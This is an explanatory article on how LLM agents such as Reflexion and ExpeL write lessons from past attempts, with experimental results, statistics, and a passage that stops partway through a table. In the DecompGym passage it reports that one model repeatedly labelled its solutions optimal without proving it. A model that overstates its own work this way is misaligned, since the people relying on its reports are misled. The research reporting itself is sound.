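# Insight summaries for LLM agents: how Reflexion and ExpeL write lessons from experience, and why general lessons rarely settle the next action

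## How does an LLM agent choose an action, and where does a written lesson enter?

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task in several steps. The model reads a description of its situation, picks an action, reads the result, and picks again until the task is done or the agent reaches a step limit. The agent's environment can be a website, a code repository, a search engine or a text game.

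The model learns during training, when an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, so an agent that fails at a task today will probably go about it in much the same way tomorrow. Retraining after every failure is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it at all when a company keeps the weights private. In 2023 researchers began to try a cheaper method, in which the model writes down in ordinary language what it could learn from earlier attempts and receives that text the next time. Reflexion, a method from that year, does this after a failed attempt at a single task. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to general lessons for tasks that the agent has not met before.

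### The agent loop

Reflexion and ExpeL both build on ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a format that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced. Each step begins with an observation from the environment. The model may then write a thought, a sentence or two of reasoning that doesn't change the environment but stays in the text the model reads from then on. The step ends when the model writes an action, which the environment carries out. The full record of an attempt, including its outcome, is called a trajectory.

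One of the ReAct examples takes place in a simulated kitchen, where the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. It first looks through cabinets and drawers. Once it has found a knife on countertop 2, five steps remain:

1. Take the knife from countertop 2.
2. Go to the sink, after a thought noting that the knife needs cleaning next.
3. Clean the knife in the sink.
4. Go to countertop 1.
5. Put the knife down.

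The same model failed this task when its prompt contained no thoughts. It found the knife but tried to clean it while standing at a countertop. The environment returned "Nothing happens", and the model kept repeating the same sequence of commands. In another variant, where the thoughts could only restate the current goal, the model wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, picked up a dirty one, and put it on the countertop unwashed. Yao and colleagues suspect that the wording of the thought misled it.

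The best ReAct prompt succeeded on 71% of the household tasks, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes such success mainly to worked examples in the prompt that closely resemble the test task, and finds that mixing thoughts with actions, the usual explanation, is not what helps. On either explanation, changing the prompt improved the results without any change to the model, and written lessons are meant to work the same way.

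The choice of an action can be written as

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the lesson and hₜ is the history up to step t, which consists of the task, the observations and actions so far, any thoughts, and the latest observation. The policy π assigns a probability to every possible action given hₜ and ℓ, and ~ means the agent draws its action from those probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an action such as "go to sinkbasin 1" is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, uses nearly the same formula, with retrieved memory in place of ℓ and the model's parameters frozen.

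Because the model's weights are fixed, a lesson can affect the agent's choice only as text in the prompt, alongside the instructions, the examples and the latest observation. It can make an action more or less probable, but it cannot rule one out. If its wording has little bearing on the actions currently available, the probabilities may hardly change.

Unlike the history, the lesson ℓ also has no subscript t, because in the simplest systems it enters the prompt at the start and stays the same as the situation changes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that this is a design choice, since some systems consult their memory only when a task begins and others consult it again at later steps.

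### What a prompt can carry from earlier attempts

A stored trajectory is the full record of a past attempt, shown to the agent as an example. For the knife task, it would contain every command and reply in order. The agent can copy actions from it directly, but it also includes that attempt's detours and the object names of one particular kitchen. Some papers call such trajectories raw experience.

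A reflection is a written lesson about one failed attempt, which the agent uses when it tries the same task again. After the failure at the countertop, it might read: "I tried to clean the knife before going to the sink. Next time I will go to the sink first." Luo and colleagues describe reflection as a function that takes a single trajectory and returns refined text, which the system stores separately from the trajectory.

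An insight is a general lesson that the model draws from several attempts for use in new tasks. An invented example is "Make sure you are in the right place before you use an appliance." It no longer mentions the knife, the sink or the countertop, so it can apply to a potato and a microwave. In the survey's formal version, an operator takes a batch of similar trajectories and returns a set of rules far shorter than the trajectories combined.

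In the research literature, "condensed experience" covers reflections, insights and other summaries, but not stored trajectories. Each kind has its own place in the prompt. When Reflexion retries a task, it adds the reflections from earlier failures at that task to the model's context. ExpeL puts its complete list of insights in the task instructions. It also retrieves successful trajectories from the tasks most similar to the new one and uses them in place of hand-written examples. Because an ExpeL agent reads both insights and trajectories, we can't tell from its overall score alone which of the two helped.

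### Step-level guidance

Step-level guidance is text that makes the better action more likely in the particular situation the agent is in. To make this exact, suppose that at history hₜ the agent could take either a⁺ or a⁻, and that a⁺ gives it the greater chance of completing the task if it carries on afterwards in its usual way. A lesson ℓ is step-level guidance at that point if

π(a⁺ | hₜ, ℓ) > π(a⁺ | hₜ)

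In the kitchen example, hₜ ends with the agent at a countertop, holding a knife. The better action a⁺ is to go to the sink, and a⁻ is to issue the cleaning command at the countertop. The sentence "go to the sink before cleaning" counts as step-level guidance if it raises the probability of going to the sink. Ten steps earlier, when the agent was still opening drawers, the same sentence did not help the agent choose its next action. Whether a lesson counts as step-level guidance therefore depends on the situation as well as the lesson. How specific the lesson sounds doesn't settle the question, because the criterion is its effect on the agent's choice.

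This raises three questions about any written lesson, each needing a different experiment. The first is whether the lesson raises the success rate, the share of test tasks that the agent completes. To test this, a researcher runs the agent with and without the lesson and compares the success rates. The second is whether the lesson's content changes behaviour. To test this, the researcher must replace the content with something irrelevant or wrong and check whether the agent acts differently. The third is whether the lesson improves the choice at a given step. To test this, the researcher must hold one history fixed and compare the agent's next actions with and without the lesson.

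A system that writes and retrieves lessons also uses more computation, which may itself account for a gain. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* with three add-ons that reuse material from earlier web tasks. One of them, ReasoningBank, stores written strategies drawn from successes and failures, much as ExpeL does. They compared the add-ons with a plain agent that had no memory but could take 15 steps instead of 10, which made total token use roughly similar. The plain agent also received a tidied version of each page. It had the highest average success rate with all three models tested. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed 44.8% of tasks, against 39.3% for ReasoningBank.

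Text can also make behaviour worse, as the thought about finding a clean knife seems to have done. And a real improvement at one step may barely raise the success rate. If a task has ten steps, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time but cannot recover from a mistake, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts. A lesson that makes one step perfectly reliable raises that to about 39%.

### Four test environments

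Most of the evidence on written lessons comes from four environments.

ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), is a text version of a simulated household with six types of task, such as cleaning, heating or cooling an object and putting it somewhere. It has 3,553 training tasks and 134 test tasks in rooms that do not appear in training. A failed command returns only "Nothing happens", as in the knife example.

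WebShop, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent searches, clicks and buys a product to satisfy a written request. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well the product's type, attributes, options and price match the request, and only a reward of 1 counts as success.

HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a set of about 113,000 questions, most of which need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For example, a question might ask for a singer's earlier band but identify the singer only by a later band. In the agent version, the model can search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer.

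WebArena (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a software-development site and a store-management system, and it provides tools such as a map. Automatic checks test the outcome, such as whether the right file now contains the right text, and accept any sequence of actions that produces it.

The best GPT-4 agent in the original WebArena paper completed 14.41% of the tasks, while humans completed 78.24%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that one specialised system reached 61.7% within roughly eighteen months. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 are tied for first place at 62.3%.

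Such figures are hard to compare across papers because the model, the step limit, the selection of sites and sometimes the scoring differ. The original WebArena used GPT-4 to judge some free-form answers, whereas *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a later release with audited tasks and deterministic scoring. The best way to measure a lesson's contribution is to compare the same model's results on the same tasks with and without the lesson, within one experiment.

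### How precise is a success rate?

Even inside one experiment, a success rate is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks. If an agent completes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 60%. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against with fewer than a few hundred data points, so the 5 points are a rough guide for a test set this small.

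When two agents attempt separate sets of tasks, the difference between their scores is less certain than either score. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference has a standard error of about 7. Miller recommends giving both agents the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task, which removes the noise caused by some tasks being harder for both agents. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 points. The four-point gain in the ten-step example would still be too small to distinguish from noise.

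At a 50% success rate, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 4.3 points for ALFWorld's 134 test tasks and 1.8 points for WebArena's 812 tasks. The WebArena figure is probably too low. Its annotators made the tasks from only 241 templates, so an agent that fails one task may well fail others from the same template. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions can make the standard error up to three times as large.

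The agent's own behaviour also varies by chance from run to run on identical tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. An unchanged agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which in theory removes randomness from the model's choice of words. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small early differences grew into different strategies.

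Repeating the runs reduces only this second kind of noise. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, running every task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Only adding tasks reduces the rest. If two agents score around 50% with one run per task on separate sets of tasks, each needs about 2,100 tasks for the 95% interval around a 3-point gain to exclude zero.

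## How does Reflexion turn a failed attempt into advice for the next one?

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as verbal reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to adjust the model's weights. In Reflexion, a language model turns the reward into a reflection, a few sentences that the agent reads on its next attempt.

### The algorithm

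A Reflexion system has three components. The actor carries out the task, often as a ReAct agent. The evaluator scores the finished trajectory. Depending on the task, it can be a comparison with the correct answer, a hand-written rule, another LLM, or a set of unit tests (short checks that a piece of code gives the right output). The self-reflection model, also an LLM, writes the reflections. The three work in a loop:

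1. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory τ.
2. The evaluator computes a score r from τ. If the score counts as a success, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads τ, r and the reflections already in memory, and writes a new reflection.
4. The system adds the new reflection to memory, resets the environment to its starting state, and runs the actor again with the memory in its prompt.

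The lesson ℓ from the previous section is the content of the memory, which changes only between attempts. The memory usually holds one to three reflections, because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text. Shinn and colleagues kept the last three reflections for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming. The household agent sees only the reflections from earlier attempts, whereas the programming agent also sees its previous code and the test results.

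The score is usually just pass or fail, so the self-reflection model has to identify which step went wrong, a problem known as credit assignment. It writes its answer in plain language, which Shinn and colleagues suggest could also help people monitor an agent's intentions.

ALFWorld, the simulated household, signals only that a task is complete, so Reflexion needs an extra rule to detect when an attempt has gone wrong. It ends the attempt and asks for a reflection if the agent has repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. Shinn and colleagues also tried using an LLM to decide when to stop.

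### The mug and the desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues print two attempts at the ALFWorld task "examine the mug with the desklamp", in which the agent has to pick up a mug and switch on a lamp beside it. The room has a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a safe, a laundry hamper and a garbage can.

In the first attempt, the agent writes that it will find a mug and then a desk lamp. It searches the drawers without success and goes to desk 1, where the observation lists both a mug and a desk lamp. It takes the mug. Switching on the lamp now would complete the task, but the agent writes that it needs to find a desk lamp. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and nothing happens. It then goes to desk 2, which has another mug, an alarm clock, a bowl and some pencils, but no lamp. It writes that it has found a desk lamp there and tries twice to use it. Nothing happens either time, and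 the attempt fails.

In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It adds that the lamp was on desk 1, and that next time it will go there first and then look for the mug.

The second attempt takes three actions. The agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, and turns on the lamp.

The agent's mistake in the first attempt was to walk away from desk 1. The agent instead blamed the order in which it had looked for the two objects, and Shinn and colleagues accept that explanation. But in its second attempt, the agent again took the mug before using the lamp and succeeded, which suggests that the order was not the problem. The useful part of the reflection was the fact that the lamp in that room is on desk 1. This fact counts as step-level guidance if it made the agent more likely to begin at desk 1, but we cannot tell from two trajectories whether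 the agent would have gone there anyway.

Knowing that the lamp is on desk 1 helps only because Reflexion returns the agent to the same room. In a room with the lamp on a shelf, "go to desk 1" would send the agent to the wrong place. The rest of the advice, to look for the lamp first, would still apply there, but the agent wouldn't know where to look.

### What the 2023 experiments found

On ALFWorld, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of the 134 test tasks over 12 trials. The baseline was a ReAct agent that could also retry, with the same rule for ending an attempt and the same reset, but without the reflection. Shinn and colleagues reported a difference of 22 percentage points, and the baseline stopped improving between its sixth and seventh trials. Many of the baseline's failures began when the agent acted as if it held an object it had never picked up. Because both agents could retry,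 extra attempts alone do not explain the difference, which is also far too large to be noise from the choice of 134 tasks.

On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised the accuracy of an agent that could search Wikipedia from 39% to 51% with GPT-4 and from 30% to 55% with the older text-davinci-003. After each attempt, the environment checked the agent's answer against the correct one and returned whether it was right. The baseline agents could also retry, but they never solved a question they had got wrong the first time.

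A second HotpotQA experiment tested whether a reflection adds anything to the record it summarises. The model received the relevant passages along with the question, so it didn't have to choose any searches. Shinn and colleagues first added the model's most recent trajectory to the prompt, and then a reflection as well. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over the trajectory alone. This is evidence that the wording matters, but the gain amounts to eight questions, less than two standard errors by the rough calculation in the previous section. The experiment also tested reasoning about a text, so it provides little evidence about choosing actions.

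In programming tasks, the model writes its own unit tests and uses them as the evaluator. With Reflexion, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Less reliable tests on MBPP explain much of the difference. There, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Once a wrong program passes, the loop stops and the agent submits it.

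Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the reflections one at a time, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust:

| Condition | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.60 |
| Reflections without tests | 0.52 |
| Tests without reflections | 0.60 |
| Tests and reflections | 0.68 |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing and sometimes broke working code. When it had tests but no reflections, the tests caught errors but the agent's repairs didn't fix them. This suggests that the agent needs both to improve. However, each difference of 0.08 comes from only four problems, and the standard error of a single score here is about 0.07.

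Reflexion also made no difference with starchat-beta, a much weaker model. The model solved an average of 26% of the HumanEval Python problems over eight runs, both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues conclude that only stronger models can write useful corrections for themselves.

### The WebShop failure

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Reflexion did not significantly outperform ReAct. Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because the results showed no sign of improving. They found the reflections unhelpful. They argue that in ALFWorld, each observation shows the agent what it can do next, such as which drawers it can open. In WebShop, the agent must come up with a precise search query, and a failed purchase gives it little idea of what a better query would be.

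*Retroformer* (2023), a method that trains the model that writes the reflections, had the same difficulty on WebShop. According to the paper, four retries improved the success rate by only 4%, and verbal feedback is probably not the best approach there.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined 218 WebShop reflections in the logs from the Reflexion experiments, taken from tasks on which the agent kept making little progress. In 121 of them, the agent described the symptom, such as having clicked the wrong item, but did not work out which requirement for size, colour or price the item had failed to meet. Such a reflection can be true and still not help the agent choose another product.

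### How much comes from simply trying again?

Retrying raises the success rate even if the agent learns nothing. If an agent has probability p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.2, an agent has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. This assumes a reliable success signal that lets the agent stop once it succeeds. To measure what reflection adds, a researcher has to compare the reflecting agent with one that gets the same signal and number of attempts but doesn't reflect.

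Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, did this for ALFWorld and HotpotQA, using GPT-4o-mini. Both agents shared a first attempt. If it failed, one agent continued with reflections and the other started again with no memory of it.

On ALFWorld, both agents started from the same first attempt, which succeeded on 56.7% of tasks. After three attempts, the agent with reflections had reached 76.1%, while the agent that only retried had reached 67.2%. The agent with reflections then stopped improving, and the other reached 74.6% after six attempts. Reflection therefore accounted for almost half of the reflecting agent's total gain after three attempts, but less than a tenth after six.

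On HotpotQA, both agents started at 36%. The agent with reflections finished at 49% and the one without them at 50%. Plain retries therefore solved 14 of the 64 questions that the agent first got wrong, whereas in the 2023 experiment they solved none. The two experiments used different models, but the difference suggests that the original HotpotQA baseline was unusually weak, which would make the gain from reflection look larger.

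The reflections changed what the agent did. Bai and colleagues ran further versions in which the system wrote reflections after every failure but randomly either showed them to the agent or withheld them. On ALFWorld, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 10.9% of attempts when it saw its reflections, and in 37.6% when it did not. Avoiding these repeats is worthwhile, since none of them succeeded, but across all versions only 19.5% of the changed sequences completed the ALFWorld task.

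Bai and colleagues also compared Reflexion with plain retries on newer models, allowing six attempts at each task. They used 100 WebShop requests and 640 tasks from MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page exercises such as filling in a form. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
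| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Of the six differences, only the 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is clearly distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 8 to 25 points. Reflexion failed on WebShop in 2023, so this gain shows that the failure does not hold for every model. But the agent used about 78,500 tokens per request with reflections, compared with 21,700 without.

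Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, gave each method the same budget in dollars instead of the same number of attempts. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on HumanEval, HotpotQA and an arithmetic puzzle. On all three, a simple step-by-step reasoning prompt, retried after wrong answers, solved more problems per dollar than Reflexion. Its results levelled off early on HumanEval, and they expect Reflexion to overtake it there with a larger budget.

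In many real uses, nobody tells the agent whether an attempt succeeded. Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, withheld this information until the final scoring. Their agents made five attempts at each task, with or without reflections on the earlier ones. Reflections raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt on all four benchmarks, from 49.0% to 58.8% on one set of database questions but only from 23.6% to 25.8% on command-line tasks. None of these gains was statistically significant, and each benchmark had fewer than 90 tasks. With a tree search, in which the agent can return to an earlier state and try another branch, reflections brought significant gains on two of three benchmarks. Reflection may therefore help agents that aren't told whether they succeeded, but these test sets are too small to show how much.

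### The failed attempt as a trap

Reflection can also do worse than retrying. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small coding models on 378 Python problems with up to eight retries. After a failure, the model received one of four prompts:

- the original problem and nothing else
- the problem, the failed program and a notice that it was wrong
- the same, with the actual test output in place of the notice
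- the failed program and test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the code

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of problems with the first prompt and 68.8% with each of the other three. It solved 56.6% without any retries. Compared with no retries, the test output appears to add 12 points, but the model did better when it retried without that output. With 7 billion parameters, the difference largely disappeared. The model solved 82.0% with a fresh start and 82.8% with written reflection, which used 2.5 times as many tokens.

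Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, a model's tendency to stay close to a solution it has been given. Models given their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, against 2–14% for models that started afresh. Written reflection weakened this tendency but didn't remove it. The result doesn't carry over directly to Reflexion in ALFWorld, where the agent receives its reflections but not the failed trajectory. Bai and colleagues found fewer repeats with reflections in that setting. The result applies more closely to Reflexion's programming agent, which receives its earlier code.

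Anchoring also seems to hurt stronger models less, since their failed programs are more often worth repairing. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave 12 recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models 81 problems that required writing an optimisation program with a prescribed algorithm. The first attempt failed in 119 cases. One further attempt solved 94 of these with reflection and 67 with a fresh start. After ten attempts, the totals were 117 and 110. As in ALFWorld, reflection mainly helped the agents recover sooner.

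The benefit of reflection depended heavily on the feedback. When a program did not really follow the prescribed algorithm, the reflecting model could read an LLM judge's written explanation of the defect. The next attempt passed the judge's check in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 40 of 101 for fresh starts. When the program's answer was just not good enough, the feedback contained no explanation, and the next reflective attempt succeeded in only 25 of 64 cases.

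These figures do not isolate the effect of reflection, because the reflecting agents received both the judge's explanation and their earlier code, while the other agents received neither. Most of the defects the judge found also came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which repeatedly labelled a solution as optimal without proving it. If such programs count as successes, reflection's lead after one retry shrinks from 27 cases to 8. Much of the benefit in this experiment thus came from passing on the judge's explanation.

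### When the reflection is wrong

An agent that has to explain a failure on its own can write something false, which Reflexion then puts into the next prompt. Dixit and colleagues looked for such cases in Reflexion's ALFWorld logs for GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of the 134 tasks. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. These 16 tasks produced 121 reflections, none of which named the object its task was about.

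In one case the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though every new attempt began with the correct task description.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks without any memory. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt. With reflections, it had needed seven trials for one and eight for the other. Both were of the same type as the task with the mug and the desk lamp. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, two tasks are weak evidence that the reflections caused the delay. Even without memory, the agent did not solve the other 14 tasks within ten attempts, so false reflections were not its only problem.

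The reflections became far more accurate when the self-reflection model had to work from a list of concrete failures that a program picked out of the trajectory. The program listed any repeated actions and any commands that had produced "Nothing happens". The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory, and the extra one was again a task to examine a mug with a desk lamp.

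A model can also reflect on a failure and then fail in the same way again. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports that reflection raised every tested model's pass rate on an open-ended task, but that 85.36% of attempts after a reflection repeated the original category of failure.

### Reflecting before the attempt is over

In Reflexion, the agent can use a reflection only after it has failed and started again. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) instead generated reflections during the attempt, whenever an evaluator detected confused reasoning or repeated errors, and showed them to the agent at its next step. On 250 smart-home tasks, the six models they tested scored within about one percentage point of their accuracy with ReAct.

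*Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) introduced Sweet&Sour, a method that also draws lessons from success. Whenever the agent completes a subgoal, such as finding an object it needs, the system asks it what made its approach work and what it can generalise from that. The agent can use this reflection at the next step. After the attempt, the reflection moves to long-term memory, alongside reflections on failures.

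Lippmann and colleagues tested the method on ScienceWorld, a text game with 30 kinds of science task, such as finding out whether a fork conducts electricity. Each attempt could last up to 150 steps. The game awards points for completed subgoals, up to 100 for the whole task, so an average score includes partial credit and is not a success rate. Reflexion had up to four rounds at each task.

| Agent | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
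|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 20.5 | 24.8 | 36.0 |
| Reflexion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 |
| Sweet&Sour | 32.5 | 44.6 | 54.6 |
| Sweet&Sour, failures only | 24.6 | 31.1 | 44.9 |
| Sweet&Sour, successes only | 25.8 | 32.4 | 42.3 |
| Sweet&Sour, simpler memory | 28.2 | 38.5 | 48.7 |

Sweet&Sour had the highest average with every model. Its lead over Reflexion was largest with Mistral Large 2, at 17 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, Reflexion barely improved on ReAct, much as it had failed to help starchat-beta.

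In each of the last three rows, Lippmann and colleagues remove one part of the method. With reflections on failures only, the scores fall to roughly Reflexion's level. With reflections on successes only, GPT-4o scored lower than it did with failures only, but the two smaller models scored slightly higher. The figures therefore support Lippmann and colleagues' conclusion, that reflections on success are less effective by themselves than reflections on failure, only for GPT-4o. In the final variant, the agent kept both kinds of reflection but used a simpler long-term memory like those of earlier methods. Scores fell by 4 to 6 points, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from having a reflection while the same attempt is still under way.

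Lippmann and colleagues suspect that an agent which reflects only on failure has little to draw on when it runs into trouble after a good start. On one genetics task, they saw the Reflexion agent complete several subgoals and then get stuck at its first error. With GPT-4o, Reflexion scored 22.7 on that task and Sweet&Sour scored 54.8. But Reflexion did better on one of the conductivity tasks, scoring 75.1 to Sweet&Sour's 67.3.

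Lippmann and colleagues do not report a condition with plain retries, so the gap between ReAct and Reflexion in their table may partly reflect Reflexion's extra rounds. Sweet&Sour also depends on feedback that many environments lack. ScienceWorld awards points as soon as the agent completes a subgoal. These points signal when to ask for a reflection and confirm that the preceding actions achieved something. In ALFWorld, the agent that picked up the mug at desk 1 received no such confirmation.

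## How does ExpeL draw general insights from successes and failures?

ExpeL is for an agent that has only one try at a new task, so its lessons have to come from other tasks. A Reflexion agent, by contrast, can search the same room again after failing to find a lamp. Zhao and colleagues compare the ExpeL agent to a student who works through practice problems several times and then sits the exam once. The agent first gathers attempts at training tasks, then extracts insights from them, and finally uses the insights on new tasks.

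### Gathering attempts

In the first stage, a ReAct agent attempts the training tasks, using Reflexion to retry each failed task up to three times. ExpeL keeps every trajectory, successful or not, in an experience pool.

The retries produce more successful trajectories, which the agent can later read as examples. They also produce contrastive pairs, each a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. Because the environment starts from the same state each time, any difference in outcome must come from what the agent did.

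ExpeL pairs a task's successful attempt with each failed attempt before it. A task that the agent solves on the third attempt therefore yields two pairs, while one it solves immediately yields none. If the agent never solves a task, there is no pair and no success, so the published algorithm draws no insights from the tasks that the agent finds hardest.

Zhao and colleagues gathered experience on one half of each task set and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the actions and wrote the reflections, and GPT-4 wrote the insights.

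### Extracting the insights

The second stage goes through the experience pool in a fixed order:

1. Start with an empty list of insights.
2. Give GPT-4 one contrastive pair and the current list, and ask it to change the list.
3. Repeat this for every pair, passing on the updated list each time.
4. Divide the successful trajectories into groups drawn from different tasks. A group has eight trajectories for HotpotQA and ALFWorld, and four for WebShop.
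5. Give GPT-4 each group and the current list, and ask for changes again.

The pairs are meant to reveal mistakes, and the groups to reveal habits that successful attempts have in common. GPT-4 can't rewrite the list freely. It has four operations, each of which affects an importance count attached to the insight:

| Operation | When GPT-4 should use it | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | The rule is new and relevant to other tasks | Starts at 2 |
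| EDIT | An existing rule is not general enough or could be better | +1 |
| UPVOTE | An existing rule is strongly relevant to the task | +1 |
| DOWNVOTE | An existing rule contradicts or duplicates another | −1 |

ExpeL deletes an insight when its count reaches 0. Zhao and colleagues introduced the count because even a successful trajectory can contain poor choices and suggest a bad rule, and later evidence should be able to remove that rule. GPT-4 may perform at most four operations per prompt, and only one on any existing insight.

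An invented example, again from the simulated kitchen, shows how the count moves:

| What GPT-4 reads | Operation | Insight afterwards | Count |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A failed and a successful attempt to clean a knife | ADD | "Go to the sink before you clean a knife." | 2 |
| A failed and a successful attempt to heat a potato | EDIT | "Go to the right appliance before you use it." | 3 |
| A failed and a successful attempt to cool a mug | UPVOTE | unchanged | 4 |
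| Eight successes, with a similar rule now on the list | DOWNVOTE | unchanged | 3 |

Three more downvotes, each from a separate prompt, would delete the insight. The edit in the second row raised the count and removed the mentions of the knife and the sink. The new wording covers more tasks, but an agent holding a dirty knife now has to work out that the right appliance is the sink.

A rule's count records how often GPT-4 approved of it. No agent tries out the rule during this stage, so a high count is not evidence that the rule improves an agent's actions.

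The code that Zhao and colleagues released differs a little from the paper. It uses the names AGREE and REMOVE for UPVOTE and DOWNVOTE. When the list is too long, REMOVE subtracts 3 instead of 1, which is enough to delete a new insight at once. The code also discards operations on rules that don't exist and additions whose text matches a rule already on the list.

### Why the insights come out general

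Zhao and colleagues ask for general rules throughout the prompt. When GPT-4 compares a failure with a success, it must write rules that are "GENERAL and HIGH LEVEL" critiques of the failed attempt. It must not mention the trials, so that every rule is generally applicable. One of the two listed reasons for editing a rule is that it isn't general enough. Zhao and colleagues don't ask GPT-4 to record the situation in which a rule helped.

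Details such as "go to desk 1" are worth leaving out because they don't carry over to another room. Leaving out the circumstances is a separate decision, but the prompt encourages both.

The published lists contain 20 insights for ALFWorld, 15 for WebShop and 13 for HotpotQA. The first ALFWorld insight is "Always confirm the presence of an item before attempting to interact with it." Others are more concrete, such as the advice to consider a sink basin when a task requires cleaning, which would have helped the agent that tried to clean a knife at a countertop.

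The lists also contain repeated advice, despite the instruction to downvote duplicates. Of the 13 HotpotQA insights, two are about using timelines for historical questions, two about checking the answer before finishing, and two about tracking each item's attributes when comparing several.

Zhao and colleagues give an example of the possible benefit, in which the task was to cool a pan and put it on a countertop. The ReAct agent looked for the pan on countertops and in cabinets and drawers, and failed. The ExpeL agent started with the stove burners and found the pan on the second one. One of its insights was that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. Zhao and colleagues call this a "possible influential insight". The example can't show that the insight made the difference, because the agent had also read two complete trajectories from similar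 tasks.

### One list for every task

In the third stage, the agent gets one attempt at each new task. Its prompt contains the full list of insights, then the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks (two for ALFWorld and WebShop, up to six for HotpotQA), and then the new task.

ExpeL chooses trajectories to suit the task but gives the agent the same list of insights for every task. An agent that has to heat a potato also reads about cooling, cleaning and keeping count of several identical objects. It sees the same 20 insights when it opens the first drawer and when it stands at the microwave.

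Even with a short list of insights, the agent must decide which rules apply now. Zhao and colleagues were mainly concerned with the list's length. Their lists fit in the model's context, and they suggested retrieving a selection once the lists grew longer.

Because the list is in plain language, a person can read it, delete a harmful rule or add an expert's advice, none of which is easy with a model's weights.

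### Who should write the insights?

Zhao and colleagues tested several sources of insights on the 100 HotpotQA questions. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the actions in every condition.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| ReAct, without insights | 28% |
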